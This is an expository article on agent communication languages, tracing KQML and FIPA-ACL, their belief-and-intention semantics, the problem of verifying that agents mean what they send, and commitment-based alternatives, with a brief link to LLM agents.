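# Shared meaning between software agents, from KQML and FIPA-ACL to the protocols of LLM agents

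## What were agent communication languages supposed to guarantee?

An agent communication language (ACL) is a standard set of message types, with stated meanings, for exchanges between software agents built by different people. A software agent here is a program that works with some independence on behalf of a person or an organisation. It can start an exchange as well as respond to one, and its own code determines how it handles the messages it receives. Two ACLs became models for others. American researchers designed KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, in the early 1990s, and an industry association called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) introduced FIPA-ACL in 1997.

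Programs on different machines exchanged data long before agent communication languages (ACLs) existed. With a remote procedure call, one program runs a named procedure on another computer, but the programmer on the calling side has to know which procedure to name and what it does. Labrou, Finin and Peng (1999) explain in *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* that an ACL message instead describes the state the sender wants and leaves the procedure to the receiver. ACL messages can also express propositions, rules and actions, whereas the older methods passed objects with no stated meaning. In principle, an agent could therefore question another agent whose code its own programmer had never seen. This works only if both agents interpret the message the same way, which the languages were meant to guarantee.

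### The Knowledge Sharing Effort

The problem first arose with expert systems, programs that reason from a hand-built store of facts and rules called a knowledge base. In *Enabling Technology for Knowledge Sharing*, Neches, Fikes and colleagues (1991) complained that developers built a new knowledge base from scratch for almost every system, even when an earlier one in the same field contained much of the same knowledge. They named four obstacles to reuse. Knowledge written in one formalism did not load into another. Even closely related formalisms had split into dialects, often over trivial differences. Systems had no agreed protocol for querying one another. Their vocabularies also did not match. One knowledge base might divide objects into physical and abstract ones, and another into decomposable and nondecomposable ones. Different systems called the relation "is a kind of" Isa, AKO, Subsumes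 or Parent.

From about 1990, the US defence research agency DARPA and three other bodies sponsored the Knowledge Sharing Effort, which assigned each obstacle to a working group. The group on dialects worked on a common specification for one family of formalisms. The other three groups produced the parts relevant to messages.

KIF, the Knowledge Interchange Format, was a language for the content of messages. It is a notation for first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some") with some extensions. In KIF, the expression `(salary 015-46-3946 widgets 72000)` records an employee's number, department and pay. Its designers meant it partly as an intermediate language for translation. With ten notations in use, translating directly between every pair takes 90 one-way translators, while translating through KIF takes 20.

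Ontolingua, a language with supporting tools for writing ontologies, was for defining vocabulary. An ontology is a written specification of a domain's terms, their definitions and the relations between them. *KQML as an agent communication language* (Finin, Labrou and Mayfield, 1995) illustrates the need with a physicist and a car enthusiast who understand different things by "velocity" and will misunderstand each other about fast cars until they agree on a meaning.

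KQML was for the exchange itself: who is asking or telling whom, and what kind of answer the sender wants.

The researchers deliberately kept these three parts independent. A KQML message could carry content in KIF, SQL or Prolog, and Labrou and Finin, in *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages*, describe the choice of content language as separate from the choice of ACL. This made KQML easy to attach to existing systems, but it also meant that guaranteeing shared meaning required all three parts, since KQML alone could not guarantee anything about a message's content. According to the 1995 chapter by Finin and colleagues, the standard message types were "to be interpreted identically by all interacting parties", and sentences written in KIF with the terms of a shared ontology would have only one reading, whatever the context.

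That is a strong promise about understanding, but it does not promise that the receiver will obey. *Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language* (Finin, Weber and colleagues, 1993) defines the meaning of a message through constraints on its sender, because the receiver may have different or even conflicting aims and must remain free to choose its response.

### Messages as actions

The idea of a standard message type comes from speech act theory. In lectures published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people act by speaking. For example, saying "I promise" in the right circumstances is promising. John Searle developed the theory and sorted speech acts into five classes: informing, getting someone to do something, committing oneself, expressing a state of mind, and making declarations, such as naming a ship. Agent designers mainly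 needed the theory's distinction between a proposition and what a speaker does with it. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) teach this distinction with the proposition "the door is closed", which can be used in a request to close the door, a report that it is closed, or a question whether it is.

Both ACLs therefore name the act at the head of the message and put the proposition in a separate field. FIPA calls the acts communicative acts, while KQML calls its message types performatives. KQML's term is slightly inaccurate, because in speech act theory a performative succeeds merely because the speaker says it ("I hereby request you..."), and not every KQML message type works like that. Labrou and colleagues acknowledge this but keep the word for historical reasons.

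### Inside a KQML message

The stock example in the KQML literature is a query about a share price. An agent called joe wants to know what IBM is trading at:

```
(ask-one
   :sender      joe
   :receiver    stock-server
   :language    LPROLOG
   :ontology    NYSE-TICKS
   :reply-with  ibm-stock
   :content     (PRICE IBM ?price))
```

KQML's brackets come from Lisp, the programming language of the first implementations. The keywords can appear in any order. KQML's designers thought the syntax unimportant and easy to change. KQML was not based on XML. In 1999, Labrou and colleagues were still proposing XML as a way to describe what agents can do and perhaps to replace the Lisp-like syntax.

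| Field | What it is for | What KQML software does with it |
|---|---|---|
| `ask-one` | The performative: the sender wants one answer to a question | Reads it |
| `:sender`, `:receiver` | The two parties | Reads them, to deliver the message |
| `:reply-with` | A label that the answer must repeat | Reads it, to pair answer with question |
| `:language` | The notation of the content | Reads it as a label |
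| `:ontology` | The name of the set of definitions behind the terms in the content | Reads it as a label |
| `:content` | The question, with `?price` as the blank to fill | Finds where it ends and passes it on unread |

Then stock-server replies with a `tell`. The sender and receiver are swapped, the language and ontology are the same, an `:in-reply-to` field repeats the label `ibm-stock`, and the content is now `(PRICE IBM 14)`.

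*KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) describes an implementation in which every agent has its own router, a separate process that handles all of that agent's messages. If a message gives a network address, the router sends it there. If it names a service, the router looks up the address. If it gives only a description, such as a Prolog query under a certain ontology, the router may try to find a server that can handle it, or pass the task to a facilitator, a helper agent that keeps a register of services. The router never reads the content field. The application does, using code that its programmer has written for each performative the agent supports.

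So software that passes the message along treats `NYSE-TICKS` as a string to compare with other strings. The 1993 draft by Finin and colleagues requires the constants in the content to come from the named ontology, but software that never opens the content cannot enforce this. The meaning of 14 depends on what `NYSE-TICKS` defines and on whether the programmers at both ends read those definitions the same way. They could disagree about whether it is the last sale or the current bid, whether it is in dollars, and how old it is.

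KQML reserves about two dozen performative names, such as `ask-all`, which requests every answer to a question, and `subscribe`, which requests updates whenever the answer changes. An agent may support only one or two of them, and a group of developers may add their own, but anyone who uses a reserved name must use it in the standard way.

### FIPA and its language

KQML had no official body behind it. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) was meant to provide one for agents in general, modelled on the industry groups that had standardised digital video. According to a press release by Chiariglione (1996), people from 26 companies and eight countries met in London that April to discuss it. At this stage, "physical" referred to intelligent devices for the mass market. Chiariglione (1997), in *A guided tour to FIPA*, records that representatives of five companies signed the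 founding papers in Geneva on 5 September 1996, and that the first specifications were to support four trial applications, including a personal travel assistant.

FIPA first tried a Prolog-style syntax for its ACL, then switched to KQML's so that existing KQML systems could migrate more easily. Messages in the two languages look the same apart from the names of the acts, such as `tell` in KQML and `inform` in FIPA-ACL. Their semantics differ, however. FIPA defined each act in a logic of belief and intention, using concepts that do not match those in KQML's definitions, and Labrou and colleagues concluded that exact translation between the two languages is in general impossible.

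FIPA's final standard for message structure (2002) lists thirteen fields, and only the act itself is compulsory. Most of the fields have a counterpart in KQML. The additions mainly concern conversations. One field identifies the conversation a message belongs to, another sets a deadline for the reply, and a third names the interaction protocol, an agreed pattern of messages for a task, such as a request and its permitted replies. FIPA warns developers that using the ACL without such a protocol is "an extremely ambitious undertaking".

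FIPA's notes allow senders to leave out the ontology field where the agents' community already has a common understanding of the ontology. They also leave the content for the receiver to interpret, which FIPA says matters because sender and receiver may interpret a referring expression differently. A message can therefore comply fully with the standard even though its sender and receiver take the same expression to refer to different things.

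### Four things two agents can share

Today "agent" usually means an LLM agent, a program that uses a large language model to decide what to do and what messages to send. Such an agent can read ordinary prose as well as fixed formats, without a programmer having to write a handler for each type of message.

For both kinds of agent, "understanding a message" can mean several things. In their 1994 paper, Finin and colleagues divided these into syntax, semantics and pragmatics. By pragmatics they meant knowing whom to talk to, how to find them, and how to start and keep up an exchange. A finer division makes failures easier to locate. Two agents can agree on a message's syntax, the communicative act it performs, what its terms refer to, and what follows from it in context. They can agree on one of these and still disagree on the next.

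Travel makes a fair test, since FIPA (2000) chose the booking of flights and hotels as one of its own trial scenarios. Suppose that a traveller's assistant sends a hotel's agent this invented request, in simplified notation:

```
(request
   :sender    assistant
   :receiver  hotel-desk
   :ontology  travel
   :content   (book double 04-05 2))
```

The agents first need a shared syntax. If the hotel's agent can parse the message, it finds an action called `book` with three arguments. If it expects another notation, the exchange stops and the agent replies with `not-understood`, the only act in the FIPA (2002) library of communicative acts that every agent must support. A programmer can see this reply in a log and fix the format. It is harder to spot a misreading, in which the receiver parses a message correctly but takes it to mean something the sender did not mean.

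Perhaps the hotel's programmer, used to customers who ask before they book, has written the handler for `request` so that it checks for a free room and returns the price. Both agents parse the message the same way, but the assistant treats it as placing an order while the hotel treats it as an enquiry. The traveller arrives to find no room booked. In principle, the standard rules this out, because an agent that implements an act from FIPA's library must follow the library's definition.

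Even if both sides treat the message as an order to book, they can still differ on what its terms refer to. To the assistant, `04-05` is the fourth of May, but to an American hotel it is the fifth of April. A `double` may be a room with one double bed or a room with two. The hotel's agent books what it takes the terms to mean and sends back an `agree`. In FIPA's example of this act, the `agree` repeats the requested action term for term. Such a confirmation would match the assistant's request exactly, so it would not reveal the difference in meaning. A shared ontology was supposed to prevent this kind of misunderstanding.

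Suppose, finally, that the assistant sends the same request to three hotels, intending to keep the cheapest, and treats each `agree` as a hold until the traveller decides. Each hotel treats its own `agree` as a sale and charges the card. The traveller has then paid for three rooms, even though the assistant and each hotel parsed the message the same way, took it as the same act and understood it to mean the same room and nights. FIPA defines `agree` as telling the other agent that the sender intends to carry out the action once any stated condition holds. The definition does not cover payment or cancellation. An interaction protocol would not help much either, because it specifies which replies may follow a request, but not what the traveller owes afterwards.

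The Knowledge Sharing Effort had no separate component for this last kind of agreement. The hope in the 1995 chapter was that an ontology could make every relevant detail explicit, so that context would no longer matter. An ontology for the hotel booking would have to define rooms and dates, and also when a reservation becomes binding and who pays if the traveller changes his mind.

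## What did the formal semantics say a message meant?

For its first few years, KQML had no formal semantics. Its designers described each performative in a few lines of English, which programmers could read in different ways. For example, the performative `deny` takes another performative as its content and indicates that the meaning of that performative is not true of the sender. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who had earlier developed a logic of intention, criticised this definition in 1995. *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, by Sadek, Bretier and Panaget, summarises their objection. An agent that denies a `tell` might mean that it never sent the `tell`, or that it does not believe the content. The definition also treats performatives as true or false, although KQML presents them as actions, which cannot be true or false.

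The problem also affected other performatives that the specification defined through `deny`, such as `untell`, which is a `deny` of a `tell`. A note under *Basic informative performatives* in the early specification does explain, however, that `untell` is weaker than telling the opposite, since the sender may not believe the opposite either.

Sadek and colleagues added the example of `delete-all`, which asks the receiver to remove from its knowledge base every sentence that matches a pattern. They asked whether the receiver should then believe the opposite of each sentence or have no opinion, and what it should do if the pattern matches everything, including its own rules of reasoning. Another of their examples was `evaluate`, which asks the receiver to simplify an expression. One agent might simplify 1×2×4 to 8 and another to 2×2×2. These critics worked for France Télécom and were proposing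 that FIPA adopt a rival language, so they had an interest in finding faults, but KQML's own developers also wanted a formal semantics.

Cohen and Levesque also argued that KQML's long list of performatives contained only two basic kinds of act, requesting and asserting. Sadek and colleagues complained that KQML lacked promises, which left an agent with no clear way to commit to a task. Smith and Cohen wrote in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* that without a precise semantics, designers could not be certain that they interpreted a performative as another designer had intended.

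### KQML's `tell`

Labrou and Finin made a first attempt at a formal semantics in 1994, in *A semantics approach for KQML*. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues trace the method to 1979 work by Cohen and Perrault in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2007). The method treats speaking as a kind of action and describes it the way planning programs describe other actions, by listing what must be true before it and what is true afterwards. For a message, these conditions concern the mental states of the sender and the receiver.

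Labrou and Finin, in *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, developed the approach in 1997 using four operators. BEL(A,X) means that X is true for agent A, or that A can prove it. KNOW, WANT and INT stand for knowledge, desire and intention. They apply only to actions and to agents' states, so an agent can KNOW that another agent believes the price is 14, but it cannot KNOW that the price is 14. With these operators, the definition of a `tell` from A to B with content X is:

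| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| Precondition on the sender | BEL(A,X) ∧ KNOW(A, WANT(B, KNOW(B,S))) |
| Precondition on the receiver | INT(B, KNOW(B,S)) |
| Postcondition on the sender | KNOW(A, KNOW(B, BEL(A,X))) |
| Postcondition on the receiver | KNOW(B, BEL(A,X)) |
| Completion condition | KNOW(B, BEL(A,X)) |

Here S means either "A believes X" or "A does not believe X". (The 1997 paper prints S as a statement about B's belief, apparently by mistake. The version by Vieira and colleagues refers to the sender's belief.)

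The preconditions are what must hold before agent A sends a message to agent B. For `tell`, A must believe X and know that B wants to find out whether A believes X, and B must intend to find out. The postconditions describe both agents once B has processed the message: B knows that A believes X, and A knows that B knows this. The completion condition is what holds once the message has served its purpose. For `tell`, this is the same as B's postcondition, whereas a question is complete only when the answer arrives. If B replies with `sorry` or `error`, the postconditions and the completion condition do not hold.

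Under this definition, B does not have to believe X after a `tell`. More awkwardly, A is not allowed to volunteer information. If the exchange suspends trading in IBM shares, stock-server cannot use `tell` to warn joe unless it knows that joe wants to hear about it. The restriction comes from how Labrou and Finin linked questions to answers. After an `ask-if`, the receiver knows what the sender wants to find out, and it must know this before it can reply with a `tell`. In their 1994 scheme, a `tell` could only answer a question. Labrou and colleagues later acknowledged the problem and suggested a new performative, `proactive-tell`, which requires only that A believe X and sets no precondition for B. The rest of the definition stays the same.

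Labrou and Finin gave no axioms for the operator BEL and no formal definition of the operators WANT and INT. They expected any existing theory of desire and intention to fit, so two programmers could accept the same definition of `tell` while working from different theories of what it means to want something.

### FIPA's logic of belief and intention

FIPA had a worked-out logic for its definitions, called SL, the Semantic Language. It came with Arcol, the language that Sadek and colleagues had submitted. These are the operators that matter most for messages:

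| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B_i p | Agent i believes p |
| U_i p | Agent i is uncertain about p but thinks it more likely than not |
| PG_i p | Agent i has p as a persistent goal, which it keeps until it believes p achieved or unachievable |
| I_i p | Agent i intends to bring about p, a persistent goal that leads it to act |
| Bif_i p | Agent i believes either p or not-p |
| Uif_i p | Agent i is uncertain but leans towards p or towards not-p |
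| Done(a) | Action a has just taken place |

Belief in SL follows a standard logic in which an agent's beliefs may be false but cannot contradict one another. The agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, and it is always right about its own attitudes. For example, if it believes p, it believes that it believes p.

FIPA defines each communicative act in two parts. The feasibility preconditions (FP) state what must be true of the sender for it to send the act properly. Some of them concern sincerity. Others concern relevance, so that agents do not send pointless messages. The rational effect (RE) is the result that the sender can hope for, and its reason for sending the message. The receiver need not bring it about. When i informs j that p, the definition is:

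```
FP:  B_i p ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j p ∨ Uif_j p)
RE:  B_j p
```

The sender must believe p and must not believe that the receiver already believes p, believes it is false, or leans either way. The sender does not have to check the receiver's view. The intended result is that the receiver believes p.

The relevance condition is so broad because it also separates `inform` from two other acts, `confirm` and `disconfirm`. In Arcol's first version of `inform`, the sender only had to avoid telling the receiver something it thought the receiver already believed. Sadek and colleagues then extended the condition so that an agent would never have to choose between the three acts. A sender that believes p uses `inform` if it has no idea what the receiver thinks about p, `confirm` if it believes the receiver leans towards p, and `disconfirm` to deny not-p if it believes the receiver holds or leans towards not-p.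 If it believes the receiver already accepts p, it has no need to send anything under FIPA's rules.

The definition of a request from i to j to perform action a is:

```
FP:  FP(a)[i\j] ∧ B_i Agent(j,a) ∧ ¬B_i I_j Done(a)
RE:  Done(a)
```

FP(a)[i\j] covers those preconditions of the action itself that concern the state of mind of i, the sender. The sender must also believe that j is the one who would perform the action, and must not believe that j already intends to. The hoped-for result is that j does it. An annex to the same standard has a stricter condition on j's intentions, under which i must positively believe that j does not have the action as a persistent goal. An agent with no idea of j's plans may therefore send the request under the main definition but not under the annex, although FIPA describes both texts as binding.

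A yes-or-no question, `query-if`, is a request that the other agent inform the sender whether something is true. The sender must not already believe or lean towards either answer. This makes sense for a traveller asking whether a flight has landed, but it excludes an agent that tests a new supplier by asking a question it already knows the answer to.

### One exchange in both languages

Suppose joe asks stock-server whether IBM is trading at 14, and stock-server answers that it is. Let p stand for "IBM is trading at 14".

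In KQML, stock-server first advertises that it will process such questions, which gives joe the knowledge he needs before sending an `ask-if`. Once he asks, stock-server knows that he wants to find out what it believes about p. Since stock-server believes p, it may now send `tell`. Joe then knows that stock-server believes p, though he may still doubt the price himself.

In FIPA-ACL, joe sends a `query-if`, which he may do only if he has no view on p. FIPA allows a receiver to conclude that an act's lasting preconditions hold, so stock-server can infer from the question that joe has no view on p. It then sends `inform` with content p, intending joe to believe p. According to FIPA, whether he does depends on how far he trusts stock-server to be sincere and reliable.

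| | KQML `tell` | FIPA `inform` |
|---|---|---|
| What stock-server must believe | p | p |
| What it must think about joe | That he wants to know its view of p | Anything except that he already has a view on p |
| Condition on joe | He intends to find out its view | None |
| Result | joe knows that stock-server believes p | joe believes p, if all goes well |

Sadek and colleagues translated `tell` into FIPA-ACL by changing the content from p to "I believe p", and Labrou and colleagues give the same approximation. This brings the results closer, since the rational effect is now that joe believes stock-server believes p. The sincerity condition is unchanged because in SL an agent believes p if and only if it believes that it believes p.

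The remaining conditions for KQML's `tell` and FIPA-ACL's `inform` differ. If joe has not asked, stock-server may `inform` him of its belief but may not `tell` him. If he has asked but stock-server thinks he already knows its view, it may only use `tell`. The belief operators also differ, because SL's obeys axioms and KQML's BEL has none. A translator could produce a message that usually works, but not one that is correct in exactly the same situations as the original.

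### Closing a deal, and bluffing

These conditions seem reasonable for questions and answers, but they fit trade badly. One early objection to FIPA's approach concerned a seller who ends a negotiation with "Okay, so the price is $5." The seller knows that both sides have already agreed on the price, so it believes that the buyer believes the price is $5 and cannot use `inform`. It cannot use `confirm` either, because the buyer is not uncertain, or `disconfirm`, because the buyer is not wrong. In KQML, `tell` would also be improper unless the buyer wanted to know the seller's view. Yet the remark is useful because it puts the agreed price on record and marks the end of the bargaining.

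A programmer could get around this by having the seller announce something new, such as "the negotiation is over", but then the message would no longer state the price. Oddly, the rule also lets a seller repeat the price if it keeps no record of the buyer's beliefs, but not if it tracks the negotiation carefully, because the sender is at fault only if it believes that the buyer already knows. *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction* (Poslad, 2007) lists similar cases that fixed definitions do not suit, including an agent confirming an earlier arrangement and one continuously updating information.

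Suppose the seller would accept $5 but opens at $8. This is not a lie under FIPA's definitions, because with `propose` the seller says only that it will intend to sell at $8 once the buyer wants it to, which is true. But if it adds "I cannot go below $8", it informs the buyer of something it does not believe and breaks the sincerity condition. FIPA recognised that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but put such cases outside the specification's scope.

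The buyer has little protection. FIPA allows the receiver of an `inform` to believe that the sender believes the content. The receiver's trust in the sender affects only whether it also believes the content itself. But a buyer that doubts the seller's sincerity has no good reason to believe even that the seller believes the content.

Sincerity is also hard to remove from this kind of theory. Smith and Cohen took a different approach, treating every communicative act as an attempt with a goal and a minimum result. The goal of a request is for the other agent to do the task, and the minimum result is for that agent to understand that the requester wants it done. If the requester thinks it has failed to achieve even this, it will try again. But their proof that the requester really wants the task done assumes that an agent who wants another agent to believe something also wants that agent to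 know it. Since nobody can know a falsehood, this sincerity assumption excludes deliberate deception. Smith and Cohen note that one can model situations where the assumption does not hold, but their proof would not apply there.

According to Poslad, designers adopt the assumption because it makes cooperative exchanges easier to design, though it seems unrealistic in actual e-commerce.

### The case for defining messages by beliefs

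The assumption was much more reasonable in Arcol's original setting. Sadek and colleagues had developed Arcol for ARTIMIS, a France Télécom system for cooperative dialogue with people, and were demonstrating it on a laboratory version of a telephone directory of voice services. A directory service has no reason to deceive its callers, who rarely have a reason to deceive it. The designers also added a rule of minimal cooperation, under which an agent that recognises what the other party intends adopts that intention unless it has an objection. They considered it necessary because the meaning of a question does not by itself oblige anyone to answer.

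Defining messages by beliefs and intentions let an agent plan what to say instead of following a script. If an agent's goal is to know whether a flight has arrived, it looks for an act with that effect and finds `inform`, which another agent must perform. It then looks for a way to get that agent to act and finds `request`. The agent derives its question from the definitions, so no programmer has to write a rule for it.

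The receiver can also reason from the message back to the sender's beliefs. Sadek and colleagues illustrate this with a travel assistant that asks a hotel agent for a double room with a bath and satellite television for under 300 francs. The traveller would also accept an ordinary television or none, and a shower or a shared shower. A hotel agent that only counts matching rooms answers "0", and the assistant may have to ask up to nine more questions to try the alternatives. A more cooperative hotel agent infers that the assistant believes such a room exists, and corrects the mistake by replying that it has no double rooms under 300 francs, and none with both a bath and satellite television. The assistant then knows that none of the alternatives will work at that price.

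The logic also let FIPA build its library of 22 acts from four primitives: `inform`, `request`, `confirm` and `disconfirm`. To `cancel` an action, for instance, is to disconfirm that the sender still intends the other agent to perform it. This avoids the confusion over KQML's `deny`, because the sender rejects a proposition about its own intention, and that proposition can be true or false. The logic handles promises less well, because FIPA's `agree` only informs the other agent of an intention, and under SL an agent may drop an intention once it believes the goal is unachievable.

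These advantages are greatest when the agents actually reason with beliefs and intentions. ARTIMIS did so with an inference engine that ran on the same logic that defined its messages, and Sadek and colleagues said they could guarantee that it followed the theory. FIPA applied the definitions much more widely. Its standard does not prescribe how to build an agent, and it allows for a simple Java or database program whose goals exist only in "the call stack and programming assumptions". Someone has to decide what it means for such a program to believe that IBM is trading at 14, and FIPA left the testing of such agents to further work.

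## Why could nobody check that an agent meant what it sent?

FIPA's definition of `inform` requires the sender to believe the content of its message. A parser could check the syntax of an agent's messages, but checking whether the agent obeyed the definition would require knowing what the program believed each time it sent an `inform`.

Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, uses the name "conformance testing problem" for the task of deciding whether a program respects a language's stated semantics whenever it uses that language. He thought industry was unlikely to accept a standard without a practical way to do this. When an exchange fails, the developers on both sides also need to know whose program to fix.

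### Conformance as a property of programs

Wooldridge had formalised the problem a year earlier, in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1998). In simplified form, his framework starts with a set of agents, each with a program and a set of local states. A local state is the point the program has reached in its code together with the values of its variables. The agents send messages in a communication language. A second language, the semantic language, is for stating conditions, and a function assigns to each message a condition on its sender. For FIPA's `inform`, the condition includes the sender's belief in the content. Conformance then amounts to this:

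```
Program i conforms if, for every message m and every local state s
in which i sends m, the condition assigned to m holds in s.
```

This turns each definition into an ordinary specification, like the requirement that a lift never moves with its doors open. Computer scientists already had methods for proving that programs meet such specifications, but these methods need a rule for deciding in which states a condition holds. The rule for `x > 6` is obvious, because anyone can look up the value of x. FIPA supplied no rule for "the program believes that x > 6". In its possible-worlds logic, an agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible. Nothing in the standard connects those worlds to the variables of a Java program, so the inspector has no way to determine what the program believes.

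Even with such a rule, no algorithm could always stop with the right answer, because FIPA's logic combines several mental attitudes with quantifiers ("for every", "there is"). The 1998 paper concluded that neither KQML nor FIPA's language was practically verifiable. It also described two simpler frameworks whose conditions refer directly to program states. Conformance can be checked in these frameworks, but the problem is co-NP-complete. Finding one bad state is enough to refute conformance, but ruling out every bad state can take impractically long for a large program.

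### Does the agent believe it is raining?

Munindar Singh, another computer scientist, drew a more radical conclusion from the same difficulty. When an agent sends another agent the message `inform(raining)`, an observer who wants to know whether the sender believes it is raining might look in its code for a list called `beliefs` that contains the word `raining`. But most programs have no such list, and two programs with identical lists can behave differently. One might close a greenhouse roof because `raining` is on its list, while the other never reads its list. If there is no list, the programmer can claim anything about the agent's beliefs, for instance in a code comment.

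Singh argues in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (2000) that even someone who knew exactly how an agent was built could not use existing theories to determine its beliefs uniquely. In the open systems he was interested in, such as electronic commerce, an observer would not know exactly how the agents were built, because they come from different companies with different interests.

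Singh's other objection would hold even if an agent's beliefs could be checked. Communication is public, and a message changes something between two agents whether or not they hold the right beliefs. A person who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, even if he only meant to wave to a friend. Clicking "submit" in an online shop authorises a charge to the card, whatever the customer intended. For Singh, beliefs and intentions may help a developer design an agent, but they cannot be the only basis of a standard that other developers must follow. Wooldridge, by contrast, kept the idea that a message's meaning is a condition on its sender, and looked for a condition that programs could be shown to meet.

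### What the receiver owed

FIPA's conformance rule had a further gap, separate from the problem of detecting beliefs. Labrou and colleagues explain that an agent conforms if an act's feasibility preconditions hold whenever it sends that act. Conformance does not depend on the act's rational effect, because agents were supposed to be independent. According to FIPA, a receiver is "free to ignore" even a request to stop an action already under way.

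It is reasonable to let the receiver decide whether to help, but the rule also lets it decide how to interpret the message. The hotel's agent from the earlier example, which treated an order for a room as an enquiry about prices, sent nothing improper. The closest FIPA comes to forbidding this is the principle, in an annex to its standard, that an agent that observes an act should believe that the sender intends its rational effect. On that principle, the hotel's agent should have believed that the assistant wanted a room booked. But that belief is also inside a program, and an inspector has no better way of finding it than of finding the sender's.

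Labrou and colleagues expected that programmers whose agents had no machinery for beliefs and intentions would rely on an intuitive understanding of `request` or `inform`. Two programmers with different intuitions could then both claim conformance, and no test would show that either was wrong.

### Replacing belief with knowledge

Wooldridge's 1999 paper offers a small language in which conformance can be proved. He replaced belief with a notion of knowledge taken from the theory of distributed computing, which applies to any program:

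```
Agent i knows p in state g  if  p holds in every state
that i cannot distinguish from g.
```

Two states of the whole system are indistinguishable to an agent if its own local state is the same in both. Suppose a program's variable x has the value 7. In every state that looks the same to the program, x is also 7, so the program knows that x is greater than 6. It can know this without having a list of beliefs or being able to reason.

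The language has four message types, and each sets a condition that the sender must satisfy when sending the message.

| Message | What the sender must know |
|---|---|
| `inform(p)` | That p is true |
| `ask-whether(p)` | Neither that p is true nor that it is false |
| `commit(a, p)` | That it will perform action a before p becomes true |
| `refrain(a, p)` | That it will not perform a until p becomes true |

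For `commit`, Wooldridge comments that the agent might never perform the action if p never becomes true. But his formula is stricter, because it is false for an agent that never performs the action.

As in FIPA-ACL, each message also has a rational effect that does not bind the receiver. Messages are synchronous: a sender stops and waits until the receiver has taken the message. His example is a program for agent i, which sends messages to agent j:

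```
0: set x to 5
1: if x is 5, jump to line 3
2: inform j that x is not 5
3: refrain from "inform j that x > 6" until x is 7
4: if x is greater than 6, jump to line 7
5: add 1 to x
6: jump back to line 4
7: inform j that x > 6
```

The program sets x to 5, so line 1 always jumps over line 2. Line 2 would be harmless anyway, because the program could reach it only if x were not 5. At line 3 the program commits not to announce that x is greater than 6 until x equals 7. The loop in lines 4 to 6 then raises x from 5 to 7 in steps of 1, and line 4 sends the program to line 7. There it announces that x is greater than 6. This is true, and the program knows it because x is its own variable. The program has also kept its commitment. A formal proof describes in logic everything the program can do, adds the rule that a program knows the values of its own variables, and derives each message's condition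 from the result.

This certainty limits what agents can talk about. Under this definition an agent can know only what is true, so it must be right as well as sincere. A stock server can know that its variable `price` is 14, but it can know that IBM is trading at 14 only if the system being verified includes the exchange and guarantees that the variable is never out of date. Similarly, a seller that depends on a courier cannot know that it will deliver by Friday, so it is not allowed to send a `commit` promising this, although human sellers routinely make such promises.

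The proof also requires the program's code. A company can verify its own agent or let a trusted laboratory do so, but a customer who has only the messages cannot verify it. Wooldridge presented the language as a proof of concept, not a proposed standard.

### Agents with a real belief base

A third approach kept belief but restricted the agents. Vieira and colleagues worked with AgentSpeak, a programming language Anand Rao introduced in 1996, in which beliefs are part of the program. An AgentSpeak agent has a belief base, a set of simple statements, and a library of plans its programmer wrote. When an event occurs, the agent finds the plans for that kind of event, keeps those whose conditions follow from its beliefs, and selects one to carry out.

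For such an agent, believing a statement means exactly that the statement follows from its belief base by a simple matching procedure. An inspector can therefore check whether the agent believes it is raining by examining the belief base.

Vieira and colleagues gave the language an operational semantics, a set of rules for each step a running agent can take. Each rule specifies what the agent's configuration must be before the step and how the step changes it. The configuration includes the agent's beliefs, plans and current intentions, and a mailbox for incoming and outgoing messages. The agent begins each reasoning cycle by processing a message, so the semantics covers what the receiver does with it, which the KQML and FIPA definitions had largely neglected.

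The agent also records where each belief came from. If agent j tells agent i about a concert, i can store it as `concert(a, v)[j]`. If i later sees a poster for the concert, the label becomes `[percept, j]`. A programmer can then write a plan that runs only if the agent itself has perceived a drowning person, or another that acts on an accusation of cheating only if two named witnesses have made it. An agent can therefore store what another agent told it without treating it as fact. FIPA's `inform` left that distinction to the receiver's trust in the sender, which it did not specify.

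The definitions settle how an agent processes a message, but its response still depends on its plans, so two AgentSpeak agents can store the same statement with the same label and do entirely different things with it. An agent with a belief base can still be dishonest, though an inspector with access to the agent has a way to catch it. The approach is also formally limited to AgentSpeak. Vieira and colleagues mention an old program wrapped in code that lets it send KQML messages. Nobody has defined when such a program believes anything, and much of the software that ACLs were supposed to connect was of this kind.

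### Meaning as a public commitment

In Singh's alternative semantics, sending a message creates social commitments, which are publicly recorded obligations of one agent to another. Unlike the intention that an agent reports with FIPA's `agree`, a social commitment doesn't depend on the agent's internal state, so it remains after the agent changes its mind.

In his paper of 2000, Singh writes a commitment as `C(x, y, G, p)`. The debtor x is committed to the creditor y that p holds, within a group G, such as a marketplace, whose rules apply to both. He borrows from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas the idea that a speaker makes three claims at once: that the statement is true, that the speaker is sincere, and that the speaker is entitled to make it. Each claim becomes a commitment:

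| Message from x to y | Truth | Sincerity | Entitlement, owed to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| `inform` that p | p is true | x believes p | x has reason to know p |
| `promise` p | p will come about | x intends p | x can make happen what it promises |
| `permit` p | p may come about | x does not intend to prevent p | x has the authority to release y from any duty to avoid p |

Requests are harder to fit into this scheme. Read literally, Singh's formula for a request commits the receiver to carrying it out, which would let any agent obligate any other just by asking. Singh's explanation is milder and says only that the sender expects the receiver to commit itself. The sender also commits to the group that the receiver has already agreed to accept its requests, so an agent that sends requests without that agreement is itself at fault.

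Beliefs still appear in the sincerity column, but the meaning of a message no longer depends on them alone. A creditor who doubts a factual claim can challenge it and check the facts. If the dispute is about authority, the parties can appeal to whoever runs the group. Sincerity is still as hard to check as before, and Singh concludes that this part of the meaning is unusable in open systems.

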